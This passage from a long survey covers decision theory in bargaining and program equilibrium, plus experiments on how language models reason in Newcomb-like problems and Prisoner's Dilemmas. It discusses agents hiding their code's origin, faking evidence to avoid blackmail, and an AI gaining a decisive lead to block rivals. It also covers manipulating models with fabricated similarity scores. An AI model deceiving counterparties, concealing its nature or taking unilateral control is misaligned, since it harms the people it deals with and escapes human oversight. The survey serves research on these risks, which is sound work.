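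This answer makes the responder easier to influence, because if it reads the successor's program to decide how to treat the successor, the causal reasoner can affect that decision by what it writes. The causal reasoner then has an ordinary causal reason to leave out whatever the responder is looking for. The weakness is unavoidable only if the responder ignores the program and judges the successor by its ancestry, which again raises Cohen's question of whose ancestry counts.

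One version of Yudkowsky's claim avoids this difficulty. Suppose the responder has a copy of the original causal reasoner, uses it to predict which successor the agent will build, and commits to its refusal before the successor exists. The responder doesn't need to define "offspring", because it has predicted one particular agent. The causal reasoner treats the refusal as settled and builds a successor that gives in. This is the bargaining equivalent of Retro Blackmail and requires the same conditions. The responder must have the original code and base its forecast on it, and the agent must treat that forecast as independent of its choice. This case is no reason to think that every LDT agent could do the same to every descendant.

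Cohen also argues that punishing agents for their ancestry is unfair by the critics' own standard, which lets an outcome depend on what an agent does or would do but not on where it came from. Suppose a responder accepts $5 from one firm proposer but refuses $5 from another with an identical program because a causal reasoner built the second one. The two proposers get different results for the same behavior. Critics who set aside cases in which somebody dislikes FDT agents can't consistently rely on a responder that dislikes the descendants of causal reasoners.

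Cohen treats this argument as secondary and doubts that research should ignore unfair problems. The charge of unfairness also doesn't apply equally to both of the critics' arguments. In Retro Blackmail, whether the researcher makes the demand depends on what the agent would do when it had the chance to protect itself. The researcher would leave alone an agent that began as a causal reasoner if its original code were going to install the patch.

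### Hiding where a program came from

Linda Linsefors, another participant in the debate, asked how the responder would know the successor's history. The successor could persuade the responder that it had always followed something like LDT, or leave the responder unsure. Linsefors argued that, with suitable changes to its program, the successor would no longer be exploitable.

A causal reasoner would be willing to hide its successor's origin, because doing so would cause others to treat the successor better. Suppose the responder meets a group of proposers whose origins it can't tell apart. A fraction h descend from causal reasoners and will give in to a demand for $9.99, while the rest never offer more than $5. If the responder demands $9.99 from all of them, it gets h × $9.99 on average, and if it accepts $5 from all of them, it gets $5. Demanding $9.99 is better only if h is above about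 50%, so a descendant of a causal reasoner is safe when most of the proposers are other kinds of agent.

A causal reasoner that hides its code can even do better than everyone around it. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses a case proposed by the decision theorist Wei Dai. Ninety-nine LDT agents and one causal reasoner play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas without knowing one another's code. The LDT agents all have to cooperate to avoid defecting against each other by mistake, so the causal reasoner can defect against them all.

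With the same payoffs as in the game against a copy, the causal reasoner would get 3 points in every game. If each agent played all the others once, an LDT agent would average about 1.98 points a game, because it would get 2 from each of the other 98 LDT agents and 0 from the causal reasoner. If the LDT agents could identify the causal reasoner, they could defect against it and hold it to 1 point a game.

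Concealment is less useful against the researcher in Retro Blackmail, who already has the agent's original code. The agent could try to make the researcher doubt that its current program came from that code, for example by faking evidence that outside engineers had replaced the program. Enough doubt would prevent the threat, since blackmail is worthwhile only if the agent is likely to give in. But the original code may show that the agent would fake such evidence, and a researcher who foresees this will ignore the evidence.

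Someone who reads the successor's code could also tell that it had been rewritten. If Arbital is right, the code contains an exception for forecasts based on information from before the rewriting, which an agent built to follow LDT from the start would have no reason to include. The successor could keep its code secret, but it couldn't then prove to a bargainer that it would hold firm. It could instead remove the exception and show the resulting code, but then it would behave like an LDT agent even when somebody used its old code against it.

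A causal reasoner would remove the exception if it expected to gain more from people who read the new program than it expected to lose to people who relied on the old one. In Retro Blackmail, being unable to pay looks at most $50 million worse than being able to pay. If a program that refuses blackmail would bring in more than $50 million from other parties who could read it, the causal reasoner would write that program. A researcher with the original code and accurate knowledge of those incentives would foresee this and not release the virus.

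## Whether readable code lets causal reasoners cooperate

A causal reasoner that expects others to read its program has a causal reason to write it with those readers in mind. In the game against a copy, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent picks a program for this game, and the other player reads it before the two programs play. The agent's choice affects what the other player does, so causal reasoning can favour a program that cooperates under suitable conditions.

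However, a causal reasoner defects if it is already running and the other player has already read its code, because its move can't change what the other player saw. This is what happens at the last stage of Soares and Fallenstein's timeline.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, uses this distinction to argue that agents don't need an alternative to CDT to cooperate by reading each other's code. CDT is enough for a causal reasoner that can submit a conditional program, because one program reading another is an ordinary causal process.

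### Constrained maximisers

Gauthier made a similar argument about people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for itself given what others do, so it defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it recognises as constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. Gauthier thought people can partly see one another's dispositions, and that if they can see them well enough, someone choosing a disposition should choose to be a constrained maximiser.

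How well depends on three numbers. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for its own kind and gets exploited. If everyone else defects whenever recognition fails, the average payoffs are:

Constrained maximiser: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2rq

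Constraint is the better strategy if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r, where p is the chance of successful recognition, q is the chance of exploitation, and r is the share of the population that is constrained. When half the population is constrained, successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. When only a tenth is constrained, it must be more than eleven times as likely, so the first few constrained maximisers need to be very good judges of character.

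A causal reasoner can accept all this as advice about which disposition to acquire, but it benefits only if it actually changes how it chooses.

### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

Software can make such a change easy to verify. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other's source code. A program equilibrium is a set of such programs in which no player would gain by submitting a different one.

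In the simplest cooperative example, which DiGiovanni credits to the economist Preston McAfee, a program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both authors submit this program, each gets 2. If one author switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the author who switched gets at most 1.

Suppose a causal reasoner thinks the other author will submit this conditional program with probability x and a program that always defects with probability 1 − x. Submitting the conditional program has an expected payoff of 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, while submitting a constant defector has a payoff of 1. The conditional program is therefore the better choice whenever x is above zero, and it does no worse against a defector because it defects too.

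The program's weakness is that it compares source text rather than behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a harmless comment to one copy makes the other defect. If two people wrote the same program but named a variable differently, both programs would defect and each person would get 1.

### Programs that look for a proof

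Bárász and colleagues proposed a more tolerant program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects.

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows why they still cooperate. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Here, S is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this from the source code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate.

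FairBot can't be exploited as long as its formal system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, however they are written. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting.

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length, and uses a computer to check the results. Two such FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

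Small differences in design can matter a great deal. Duclaux and colleagues pair FairBot with a program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other, and they use this symmetry to show that the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 3, and the other program gets 0.

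Some pairings remain unresolved. One program in the study defects only if its opponent is a particular named program, so it cooperates with FairBot. But FairBot would have to prove that the other program's search finds nothing, and nobody knows whether such a proof always fits within the limit. FairBot may therefore be unable to establish that a program will cooperate, even when the program does and its code is fully readable.

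### Programs that simulate each other

Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that doesn't rely on proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever if ε were zero, but a positive ε gives each simulation some chance of being the last. At an ε of 1%, two copies run 99 nested simulations on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) proves that a broader class of such programs finishes with probability one when they play each other.

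Against this program, a constant defector meets cooperation with probability ε and defection otherwise:

Always defecting: 3ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε

Always cooperating: 2

If ε is below one half, an opponent's best reply to the simulating program is to cooperate every time, rather than defect or act unpredictably. An opponent that cooperates with probability c meets cooperation with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and its average payoff is 1 + 2ε + c(1 − 2ε), which increases with c. At an ε of 1%, an opponent that always defects averages only 1.02, and the simulating program averages 0.99 against it.

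A causal reasoner choosing a program to submit against this one should therefore submit one that cooperates. The two programs needn't share a design, since *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and a proof-based one cooperate with each other.

As in Newcomb's problem, even an agent that is already running may have a causal reason to cooperate if it might be the simulation and cares about the real agent's payoff. If it is the simulation, cooperating makes the other program cooperate, which raises the real agent's payoff by 2. If it is real, cooperating lowers its payoff by 1. It should therefore cooperate if its chance of being the simulation is above one third. By the thirder's method of counting, that chance is (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is above one third exactly when ε is below one half.

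### How much others must be able to read

Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that get only partial information about each other. They prove that reading is useless if a player can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes. In that case, the only stable outcomes in which neither side randomises are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For example, if one side can test the other's program only on a fixed list of inputs, and the real game uses an input that isn't on the list, the program could cooperate in every test and still defect in the real game.

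Duclaux and colleagues use a library of eight programs to study how much information programs need about each other to cooperate. Each program gets a signal about its opponent and cooperates if it is sufficiently confident that it would cooperate with that opponent under full information. When the programs require 50% confidence, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium once signals about behaviour remove 14% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent is. At 80% confidence, the signals have to remove 48%, and programs that require certainty need complete transparency.

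Like Gauthier's condition, these thresholds measure how well others must be able to recognise a cooperator before an agent benefits from being one. They depend on the library and on the assumption that the unresolved proof searches fail. If those searches succeed, full cooperation still appears at high levels of transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

### Who gets what

Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither programmer gains by changing only their own program. Duclaux and colleagues find three groups of equilibria in their library: one with full cooperation, one with mutual defection, and one in which the programs cooperate 11 times out of 18. When they simulate populations in which successful programs spread, every population ends up cooperating fully, but a programmer facing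 a single opponent can't rely on that process.

There are also many ways to share the gains. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a folk theorem under which programs that read each other can sustain any feasible division of payoffs that leaves each player at least as well off as it could guarantee by itself.

The division can be very unequal. Suppose Alice's program recognises Bob's and defects against it 49% of the time, cooperating otherwise. Bob's program recognises Alice's and always cooperates. Each defects against any other program. The average payoffs are:

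Alice: 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.49

Bob: 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02

Neither player gains by switching programs, since the other's program would then always defect and the switcher would earn at most 1. Alice gets almost 99% of the pair's total gain over mutual defection, much as the stubborn responder takes $9.99 of the $10. Swapping the names gives an equally stable arrangement that favours Bob, and the players can't use the code to choose between the two.

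### Races to commit first

If the first program submitted shapes how others respond, every agent has a reason to submit early. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warns that agents who choose purely by expected consequences will want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. By Kokotajlo's definition, such agents don't care whether someone's past malice produced their options. A rival who has already made a harsh demand can therefore expect them to give in if that now has the best expected consequences.

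Alice and Bob's game shows the temptation. Suppose each can submit one of three programs. A tough one makes Alice's demand and defects against anyone who refuses it. An accommodating one cooperates with any program that leaves it more than 1 on average. A strict one cooperates only with programs that always cooperate with it. The payoffs to the author of the program on the left are:

| | Other is tough | Other is accommodating | Other is strict |
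|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 1 | 2.49 | 1 |
| Accommodating | 1.02 | 2 | 2 |
| Strict | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The accommodating program does at least as well as the strict one, whatever the other author has submitted. A causal reasoner that treats the other program as fixed will therefore submit the accommodating one. But an author who foresees this will submit the tough program and get 2.49. If each author expects the other to accommodate, both submit the tough program and get 1.

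Enough strict programs can remove the temptation to write a tough one. If a share *a* of authors accommodate and a share *e* write strict programs, a tough program earns 1 + 1.49*a* and a strict one earns 1 + *a* + *e*. The tough program earns more only if accommodating authors outnumber strict ones by more than about two to one.

Some people hope that highly capable agents will all commit to making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones, as Arbital's bargaining rule recommends. DiGiovanni argues that this works only if nearly all such agents adopt the same policy, or if the others choose their policies in response to one's own. An agent that commits to fairness before learning the other side's demand has little reason to be confident that the other side is waiting to respond to its commitment.

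Agents that share a decision theory won't necessarily make the same demand either. Two FDT agents may model the situation differently, start from different beliefs, or have learned to bargain against different opponents. One agent's decision to ask for half may then have little logical connection with what the other asks for. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't remove the problem, since each agent gains bargaining power by ignoring what the other has demanded. They are again playing chicken, in which each will drive straight on if it is confident enough that the other will swerve.

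DiGiovanni also examines Yudkowsky's suggestion for making disagreements less harmful. Each side starts with the outcome it considers fair, perhaps 100 points each, and then lists outcomes that are progressively worse for both sides but cost itself more, such as 98 points for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two lists should meet somewhere short of open conflict, and neither side gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. But an agent that expects its opponent to back down may refuse to take part, for fear that the opponent will demand more once it is safe from the worst outcome. The opponent could promise not to, but would have to prove how it would have behaved if the agent had refused.

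DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand than a harsh one. The disagreement is over whether agents are certain to avoid it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, notes in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that the ability to make credible commitments can help in a Prisoner's Dilemma but can also let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

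The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a superintelligent AI could resist pressure from a rival by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the method might keep a small overlap between demands from escalating.

### Tests with language models

For a long time, few programs could make much use of an opponent's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which the entrants received each other's source code. The top three ignored the code and played at random.

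Language models can often predict from a program's code whether it will cooperate. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested them on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced every name in the code. All the models did worse on programs that used randomness.

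In a second experiment, copies of the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play each other. Some were told to maximise their payoffs, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pair wrote programs over ten rounds, and before each new round the models could study the opponent's previous program. A judging model classed fewer than 10% of the later programs as unrelated to what the opponent had written. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In simulated evolution, both honest and deceptive populations were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the plain payoff maximisers took over in a more complicated coin-collecting game.

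This is weak evidence that readable code produces cooperation in a single encounter. Each program played ten moves of the dilemma in a row, so it could reward and punish its opponent without reading the opponent's code. The programs the models wrote in the first round inspected the opponent's code most, and later ones relied mainly on the history of play.

Lin and colleagues had o4-mini read its partner's program and repeatedly revise its own in reply. In three simple games, the pair reached the best possible result, in one of them after a single revision. In a task where two agents had to gather food together, their results were unstable and got worse in the later stages. The same outcome was best for both players in all these games, so the experiment tested whether models can coordinate through code when neither can gain by betraying the other.

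Glass replaced programs with short written strategies. In each round, one player could split an endowment of 60 equally or keep it all, and Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided what the first player's strategy required. Nine strategies played every possible pairing, including against themselves:

| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with it | 59.1 |
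| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except those who share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

Two other models that judged the same pairings agreed with at least 96% of the decisions. Players gave up little by cooperating in this game, because the scoring made a share received worth about five times what a player lost by giving one. The judge also helped cooperation by choosing sharing when two Mirrors met, although taking was equally consistent with their rules.

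Glass concludes that games of this kind reward functional rather than causal decision theory, because taking yields more in any single round. That fits an agent that decides round by round. But an author who writes the strategy beforehand causally affects how others treat it, so a causal reasoner could submit Mirror for ordinary causal reasons.

Models usually defect when they must choose a move directly instead of submitting a program. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs, and the recent models always defected. Binding contracts and mediators were the most effective ways to get models to cooperate. A mediator announces in advance how it will play for those who delegate their decision to it, depending on who else delegates. Delegating therefore has good causal effects, much like submitting a conditional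 program.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models that were already running and knew only how similar their opponent was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Each model played ten trials at each similarity level. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and tended to reason, as a causal reasoner would, that the other player's decision was outside its control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten trials at 80% similarity but in none at 100%.

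The cooperative models often reasoned that a similar opponent would probably make the same choice, which is an evidential argument. But their cooperation is easy to trigger by mistake. Three of the models sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that measured only random noise.

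## Whether powerful AI systems would meet such counterparties

A model that plays badly in these experiments loses a few points. A powerful AI system would lose something important by reasoning causally only if four conditions held together: the system reasoned causally when the stakes were high, another party could predict it or read its code, that party would gain by exploiting it, and the system could not avoid that party.

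Whether these conditions hold matters when designing an AI system, but not when developing a theory of ideal rationality. Barnett notes in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that such a theory has to cope with every problem, however unlikely. Someone choosing a theory to program into an AI system can reasonably ignore problems the system would never face.

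### Who could predict an AI system

Barnett thinks an AI system is far more likely than a human to exist alongside copies of itself and to have source code that others can read and exploit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a more general reason to expect others to predict an agent. An agent that is part of the world it acts in should be able to think about itself in the same way it thinks about other objects, and other reasoners in that world should be able to think about it too.

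Current language models are already exposed in this way. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights or bought access to it can test an offer on the model privately before making the offer for real. The model's answers vary because it picks its words partly at random, but a seller can still profit from the Adversarial Offer if she predicts correctly more than half the time and adjusts the prize to suit her accuracy.

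There is also a financial incentive to exploit such agents. Kundu and colleagues point out that AI agents now deal with one another in consumer markets, automated bidding and finance, and that many of them run on the same few models. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the other two conditions, which are whether a powerful system would reason causally and whether it could avoid everyone who could exploit that.

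### A first system without rivals

In the 2018 discussion about Son-of-CDT, Cohen put the chance of a good outcome above 99% if humanity built a superintelligent causal reasoner with the right goals. An estimate that high doesn't require any one of the four conditions for a bad outcome to be very unlikely. If each had a 32% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 1% of the time.

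Cohen argued in part that nobody could single out a causal reasoner's descendants for bad treatment. He also argued, independently of this, that if the causal reasoner is the first system of its kind and has no limits on what it may do, it will gain a decisive lead and prevent anyone from building anything able to challenge it. The bargainer who would hold out for $9.99 would then never exist.

Cohen applied the same argument to more limited systems. In his view, a first system counts as a success only if it can prevent dangerous rivals, and once designers know how to achieve that, a better decision theory adds nothing. He wanted researchers to spend less time on decision theory and more on problems such as how to give a system goals about the outside world. But he admitted that resting his whole case on the decisive lead would be a large concession, because the argument allows that a causal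 reasoner would lose to a capable rival if it met one.

It also depends on a single system pulling far ahead before any such rival appears. Kundu and colleagues tested models from seven developers. If several developers reached superintelligence at about the same time, their systems would have to bargain with each other. Someone who had kept a system's original code could also try to blackmail it early on, while it was still weak enough to threaten.

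Copies of the system are less of a problem. Identical causal reasoners defect against each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma when each tries to maximize its own payoff. If all the copies have the same goal for the world, their payoffs don't conflict and the dilemma doesn't arise.

Even if an AI system were ahead of everyone on Earth, there would still be agents it could reason about but not reach, such as distant civilisations. An unlimited system might take these agents' likely demands into account, and it could not stop anyone from building such agents.

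### Causal reasoning for a limited task

Yudkowsky's position in the same discussion allows for a causal reasoner designed to avoid these encounters. He thinks the first highly capable system should have the single, modest job of keeping the next one from destroying the world. That next system might be built perhaps three months later by people who have not given it safe goals. A causal reasoner might manage this job within the three limits mentioned earlier, on what it considers, how broadly capable it is and whether it can rewrite itself. The limit on rewriting is meant to preserve the other two.

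Yudkowsky rejects causal reasoning for ambitious projects, such as a system meant to work out what humanity would want if it knew more and then act on it. He also doesn't think anyone should attempt such a project with a first system, so he and Cohen disagree less about that system than their exchange suggests. Both would accept a causal reasoner that stops dangerous rivals, but Cohen would also trust an unlimited one to choose its own replacement.

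Even for the limited task, Yudkowsky wants designers to understand the logical decision theories, because those theories show which lines of thought a causal reasoner has to be kept away from. He compares the designer to a programmer choosing between two ways of sorting a list. He would trust a programmer who picked the simpler method because it was easier to debug, but only if they also understood the more complicated one.

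Some researchers close to Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, see the strange advice that CDT and EDT give as a sign that people don't yet understand how decision-making works. They say the fear of somebody building CDT into an AI system was never their main reason for working on decision theory. On this view, the research would be worth doing even if no AI system ever met a predictor.

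### Subtler mistakes

Wei Dai worries less about an advanced system settling on CDT or Son-of-CDT than about it making a less obvious mistake in decision theory, such as simulating another agent for too long. Suppose two systems have $10 to divide, and the first won't decide what to accept until it has simulated the second and learned its demand. If the second foresees this, it gains by committing to accept no less than $9, because the first will discover the commitment and settle for the remaining dollar. If the first had resolved before the simulation to refuse anything under $5, the second would have had no reason to demand $9.

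A system could make this mistake without reasoning causally. It only needs to learn something when it would have done better to commit to its policy first. Wei Dai also mentions commitment races, which no decision theory has clearly solved.

Any theory that people choose now may have flaws that others could exploit, so Wei Dai would rather have an advanced system do careful philosophy and find better theories before it puts much computing power into anything else. Yudkowsky had already opposed such plans in 2012. He doubted that designers who had no idea how to answer a philosophical question could know that a computation would answer it correctly.

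Wei Dai's worry makes the first of the four conditions less important, because a system that has abandoned causal reasoning may still be easy to exploit.

### What language models say

Oesterheld and others published a set of questions in 2024 to measure how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems. The current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them new, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities. Of these, 407 have an objectively correct answer, for example because they ask what CDT would recommend, and guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, for example on whether to take one box.

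Models can answer nearly all of the factual questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right.

In the 2024 work, models with higher scores on the factual questions also agreed more often with EDT on the questions of opinion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports the same result for newer Claude models. It also reports that both scores and agreement with EDT rise when a model uses more computation to answer.

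In the question set's groups of questions about a single scenario, a model's overall ability helped to predict its opinion even after controlling for how well it understood that scenario. So the trend isn't entirely due to more capable models being more reliable at applying a leaning that all models share.

A later analysis found a correlation of 0.97 between ability and rejection of causal decision theory among Anthropic's models, and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Release date predicts the opinions of Anthropic's leading models equally well, so the cause could be anything that changed over the same period, such as their training data.

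Agreement with EDT may also be the wrong description. EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all the DTBench questions, so a model that followed FDT would look like an evidential reasoner. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

| Mythos 5's conclusion | Transcripts | Chose FDT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT and not with CDT | 90 | 90 |
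| FDT agrees with CDT and not with EDT | 12 | 10 |

This pattern fits FDT better than EDT, although the table relies on the model's own account of what FDT recommends. An older model fits FDT less well. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Claude model, one of the question set's makers sorted 17 questions on which that model had not fully agreed with EDT. FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, so the model had not fully agreed with FDT on those either.

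Some questions also measure other opinions. One is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that a program will train an agent to act more in line with CDT than with EDT. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. That counts as the causal answer, but the model may have said no because it thought assistants needn't report such things.

Models' answers are also hard to interpret because their training data includes the literature on these problems. In one of the transcripts that Anthropic prints, Mythos 5 identified the problem as Evidential Blackmail and gave the answer that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, describing it as the expected one. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected its choice. The transcript shows that the model can reproduce the view of FDT's supporters, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do if a real blackmailer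 wrote to it.

Small changes in wording also affect how models answer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked directly which decision theory is best. But in another test, Fable chose two boxes by default and switched to one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

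### What models do in games

Kundu and colleagues' similarity experiments come closer to measuring behaviour, because the models had to make moves that earned points. Most models defected at low similarity scores and cooperated at high ones.

They were still choosing mostly for their own payoff. A second model checked their written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Concern for their own payoff was important throughout, while concern for the joint total was mostly absent. The argument that similar players will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases.

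How high the score has to be depends on what the other player does when it doesn't act alike. Let b be the chance that it makes the same move. With the payoffs used in the game against a copy, cooperating is worth 2b in either case:

| If the other player doesn't match the move, it | Defecting is worth | Cooperating is better if b is above |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 1 | 50% |
| Makes the opposite move | 3 − 2b | 75% |

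Most of the models that did this calculation assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. That assumption justifies cooperating at any score above 50%, but the models that reached full cooperation did so only at scores of 60% to 80%. Causal reasoning recommends defecting whatever the score.

Kundu and colleagues then replaced the made-up scores with measured ones. They gave five models the same sets of questions, computed how similar each pair's responses were, and had the models play each other knowing the score. They also tried scores that the models themselves assigned after reading the other's answers and reasoning. Mutual defection would earn 1 point each and mutual cooperation 2:

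| Questions behind the score | Average payoff, score from a formula | Average payoff, score judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The models' choices depended little on what the score measured. In the earlier trials with invented scores, most models treated a score from a personality test much like one from Newcomb-like problems, although the latter is better evidence of how the other player will choose. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly disregarded scores based on random coin tosses or die rolls, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score reached 100%.

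This opens a way to exploit models that do *not* reason causally. An opponent could claim to be a near-copy and then defect, earning 3 points while a model that cooperated because of the claim got 0. A causal reasoner would have defected anyway, so it would lose nothing from the lie. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate AI agents.

Neither DTBench nor these games test a model against someone who has predicted its choice and acted on the prediction. A direct test would be simple to build. An experimenter could show a model the Adversarial Offer many times in private, note which box it usually buys, and leave that box empty when making the real offer. If the model bought box 1 in 70% of cases and box 2 in the other 30%, the experimenter would gain an average of $1 − 0.3 × $3 = $0.10 per sale. The test would show whether a model that endorses FDT in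 discussion also declines to buy.

### What training rewards

Designers don't usually choose a decision theory for a language model. The model learns its decision-making habits from its training text and from reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Anthropic cites an argument by Alex Mallen that reinforcement learning may favour causal decision theory (CDT), because many reinforcement learning methods select actions that cause high reward.

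Whether this happens in a Newcomb-like problem depends on what the predictor tracks. Suppose the transparent box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and an agent in training takes one box 90% of the time at random. A predictor who knows this percentage but not the individual choices fills the opaque box 90% of the time. The box is then equally likely to be full whichever act the agent happens to pick:

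One-boxing earns 0.9 × $10 = $9

Two-boxing earns 0.9 × $10 + $1 = $10

Two-boxing earns more than one-boxing, so training makes it more common. The predictor responds by filling the box less often, but two-boxing still earns $1 more at every stage. The agent starts out earning about $9 and ends up taking both boxes and earning about $1.

If the predictor instead foresees each individual choice, one-boxing earns $10 and two-boxing earns $1. The same training then produces a one-boxer, even though the agent has no information about why one-boxing earns more. A method that tested whole policies and kept the one that earned the most would favour one-boxing with either predictor.

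Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse studied such environments in 2021. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), their main result is that agents that learn how much each act is worth can settle only on ratifiable policies, and may never settle on the best one. In the first example above, two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not. This kind of training can therefore lead an agent to act as a causal reasoner would, even if nobody programmed it to.

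A training environment can contain such a predictor. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that keep a copy of the agent, train it on an altered history, and use it to find out what the real agent would have done.

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares policies directly. It faces the same $1 and $10 boxes and a predictor of accuracy α who reads its policy. If the agent takes one box with probability p, it earns on average:

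$10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + $1 × (1 − p)

The agent's expected payoff rises with p, its probability of taking one box, when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box earns $9 on average, and always taking both earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent chose the best policy both above and below this threshold.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the forecast depends on its policy, and they note that nothing was left for it to learn. The agent takes one box because its model lets the boxes' contents vary with its policy, not because it uses a worst-case rule. The worst-case buyer whom Oesterheld and Conitzer describe would take both boxes, because he treats their contents as independent of his choice.

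An August 2026 experiment shows that training can push a language model towards CDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

The model produced 16 answers for each version. The researchers scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, then trained the model to favor answers that beat the group's average. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so it scores (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. A defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so it scores 24/15, or 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training strengthens defection, even though the average would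 be 1 if all 16 answers cooperated and 0 if they all defected.

After 70 rounds of training in a game, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory. On DTBench's questions of opinion, 24 answers changed from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Before training, Kimi never agreed in 20 attempts that it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, but afterwards it agreed 18 times.

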